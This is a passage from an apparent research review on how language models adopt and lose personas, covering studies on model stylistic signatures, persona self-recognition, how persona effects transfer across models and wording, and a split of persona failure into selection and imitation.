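where $\mu$ is the centre of a model's replies and $W$ their spread. Divided by $W_A$, this is never below 1, and two identical clusters would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are therefore better evidence than the scores.

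When different models debated, they moved towards each other's regions, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved. The models clearly treat a partner's text as evidence about how to write, and some give it much more weight than others.

### The model's own signature

If a persona prompt simply selected a component of human text, two models playing the same pirate should write much alike. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) tested something close to this on a simulated social network in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. Five open models took turns playing the same personas, which came from a real social network for AI agents. Roytburg and Ippolito then trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences in the resulting 145,090 posts and comments.

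Given a single text, one classifier identified which of 43 personas had written it 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. Another identified which of the five models had written it 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas absent from the classifier's training data. These accuracies are not directly comparable because there were fewer models than personas to choose from. Average word use allows a more direct comparison. For 92% of model-persona pairs, the pair with the most similar word use was the same model playing a different persona.

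Personas also had a clear effect, but mostly on what the agents wrote about. Given all of an agent's posts, a classifier based on meaning identified the persona 83% of the time. One based on style alone identified the persona only 22% of the time, but still identified the model 76% of the time.

Tilting could explain why a model's pirate and librarian personas share a signature that a classifier can recognise even in personas it wasn't trained on, because a reward during post-training changes every persona in the same direction. Differences in training data could give each model a slightly different pirate, but they wouldn't explain the shared signature. All five models had been post-trained, so repeating the experiment with base models would show how much of the signature comes from post-training.

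A model also treats its own personas unequally. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as 22 personas. It then read the summaries, either as one of these personas or as the plain assistant, and classified each as its own writing or not.

Each persona was more likely than any other reader to claim its own summaries, with an average probability of 78%. The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries 89% of the time and the pirate's 5% of the time. Some judgements were lopsided. For example, the pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

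G. looked for a rule behind these judgements using entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are as it reads. Write $H_e(g)$ for the average entropy when persona $e$ reads text by persona $g$. For the assistant, the best guide was how much more uncertain it was than the text's actual writer:

$$H_{\text{assistant}}(g)-H_g(g).$$

The larger this gap, the less often the assistant claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81). For distinctive personas such as the pirate, comparing the reader with the writer did not work. What worked better was to compare the reader with the assistant:

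$$H_{\text{assistant}}(g)-H_e(g).$$

The pirate persona tends to claim a text as its own if the text is more predictable to it than to the assistant, even if the dragon persona wrote it. G. tried 22 other personas as the comparison, and none worked as well as the assistant across the distinctive readers.

G. speculates that the model runs a Bayesian test with only two hypotheses, itself and the assistant. An ideal predictor would also include the dragon, which, even with a tiny prior, should become the most probable hypothesis given a sentence full of dragonish phrases. The result therefore fits a network that represents personas as departures from the assistant better than one that compares a full list of characters. The rule is only a partial account, since its predictions for readers left out of the fit correlated at 0.47 with the actual judgements.

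The same work demonstrates on a small scale how evidence builds up within a reply. Llama answered a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and G. measured how surprising each answer was to the model under a plain assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high as under the matching character prompt, and by token 80 the ratio was smaller. Part of this decline is automatic, because a running average keeps falling after an early burst of surprise. Still, in-character text seems to shift the model's predictions within a few dozen tokens. Together with the slow loss of assigned characters over many rounds, this suggests that evidence affects the model's predictions quickly but that the effect doesn't last.

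### Different models and different wording

If a persona corresponded to one component, it should also have the same effect however the prompt describes it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's answers change when one attribute of the persona changes. If describing a person as risk-taking instead of cautious raises the odds of answer A from 1 to 2, the effect is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The paper measured this effect for 57 attributes in seven open model families, before and after post-training.

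The gain is the ratio of the later effect to the earlier one. If post-training made a model more responsive to personas in general, one gain would fit every attribute. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. Fitting separate gains for each attribute and type of task modestly but significantly improved predictions on new questions for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

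These patterns rarely carried over to other models. Zhou and colleagues took the gains from one family, adjusted their overall strength and applied them to another. In 40 of 42 cases, the transferred gains gave worse predictions than a single gain used for everything.

Rewording the prompt caused problems even within a single model. In all six model pairs tested, gains measured with the original wording and only rescaled predicted worse than gains fitted anew. Changing the examples in the prompt or the country it mentioned often did less harm. The rewording also changed the perspective from which the model answered, so the prompts may not have described quite the same person. Even so, the tendencies that an attribute selects seem to depend on how the prompt expresses it.

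### Wrong weights or poor imitation

A model can fail to sound like a pirate because it has stopped playing the pirate, or because it plays the pirate badly. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, separate these as selection and realization. For a task $x$ and a persona description $p$, the probability of a response $\tau$ is

$$\pi(\tau\mid x,p)=\int q(z\mid x,p)\,P(\tau\mid x,z)\,dz.$$

Here $z$ is the persona that the model adopts for this task, $q$ is how it selects one, and $P$ is how it carries that persona out. In a mixture, $q$ corresponds to the posterior weights and $P$ to the components. Let $J(q,P)$ be the average quality of the responses, and let stars mark the ideal versions. The total shortfall then splits exactly in two:

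$$J(q^*,P^*)-J(q,P)=\bigl[J(q^*,P^*)-J(q,P^*)\bigr]+\bigl[J(q,P^*)-J(q,P)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the loss from selecting the wrong persona, and the second is the loss from carrying out the selected one badly.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to a persona that asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, questions false premises and holds its position unless the evidence changes. A fixed prompt describing this persona improved Qwen3-8B on 6 of 12 measures and made it worse on the other 6. On one test, the model asked for clarification in 82% of the cases where it should have, up from 71%, but answered directly in 54% of the cases where it should have, down from 73%. The prompt had made the persona more inquisitive whether or not the task called for it.

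Zhang and colleagues then trained the model in two stages, first on descriptions and examples of the persona, then with rewards for choosing the right action and performing it well. Without any persona prompt, the trained model scored 85% and 77% on the same test, and it beat the original on 10 of the 12 measures. A model trained with the rewards alone almost always answered and never asked for clarification. Zhang and colleagues can observe only the action, not $z$, so their measure of selection is indirect. They also tested separate tasks and did not follow a persona through a long conversation.

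The distinction suggests that much of the instability in the drift studies comes from changes in the weights on the personas. Characters in the hundred-round dialogues moved towards the ordinary assistant, as they would if the model had gone back to playing it. The quick resets in the coding sessions also suggest that the models could still produce their usual manner and had only stopped selecting it. The stylistic signature in the social network is more likely to come from imperfect imitation. Those agents were reminded of their persona at every turn, so the right persona should have kept most of the weight, yet their style still identified the model.

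Average fidelity curves cannot show whether a persona fades because its weight has fallen or because the model imitates it less well. Suppose replies score 0.9 for piratical style when the model imitates a pirate well and 0 when it speaks as the assistant, and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the weights have shifted, about a third of the replies should score 0 and the rest 0.9, whereas if the imitation has weakened, nearly all of them should score about 0.6. Researchers could check this by sampling many replies at the same point in a conversation and plotting the individual scores. The test is less decisive if personas are points in a space of traits, because a model could then select a mildly piratical persona and imitate it accurately, which would also produce scores near 0.6.
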